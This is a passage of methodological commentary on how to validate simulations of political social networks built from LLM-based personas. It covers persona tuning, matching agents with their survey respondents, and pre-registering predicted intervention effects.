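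Choosing a persona because it gives 21.5 percent cross-party ties does not validate it either, since with enough sentences to delete, some combination will probably produce that figure. Michailidis and colleagues remove sentences to test how sensitive the results are, not to find the right persona. A researcher who tuned a persona this way would have to test it on a different outcome, such as who replies to whom, and preferably on a different group of users.

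The human data should also come from the people the personas describe. Michailidis and colleagues had to compare agents based on 2020 survey respondents with legislators and with politically interested Twitter users from 2012. If a few hundred survey respondents agreed to share their accounts, researchers could compare each agent's party ratings, reposts and follows with those of the person it was based on. They could then see whether a simulated network is too divided because its agents dislike the other party too much, or because they act on that dislike more often than people do.

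The most convincing way to test a simulated intervention is to publish its predicted effect before anyone runs the human experiment, as Li and colleagues propose. This also removes the worry that the model has already seen the result. Their untested finding that moving two news posts up the feed has a sevenfold effect would be a good candidate, because an effect that large could be confirmed or refuted by a modest trial with real users.
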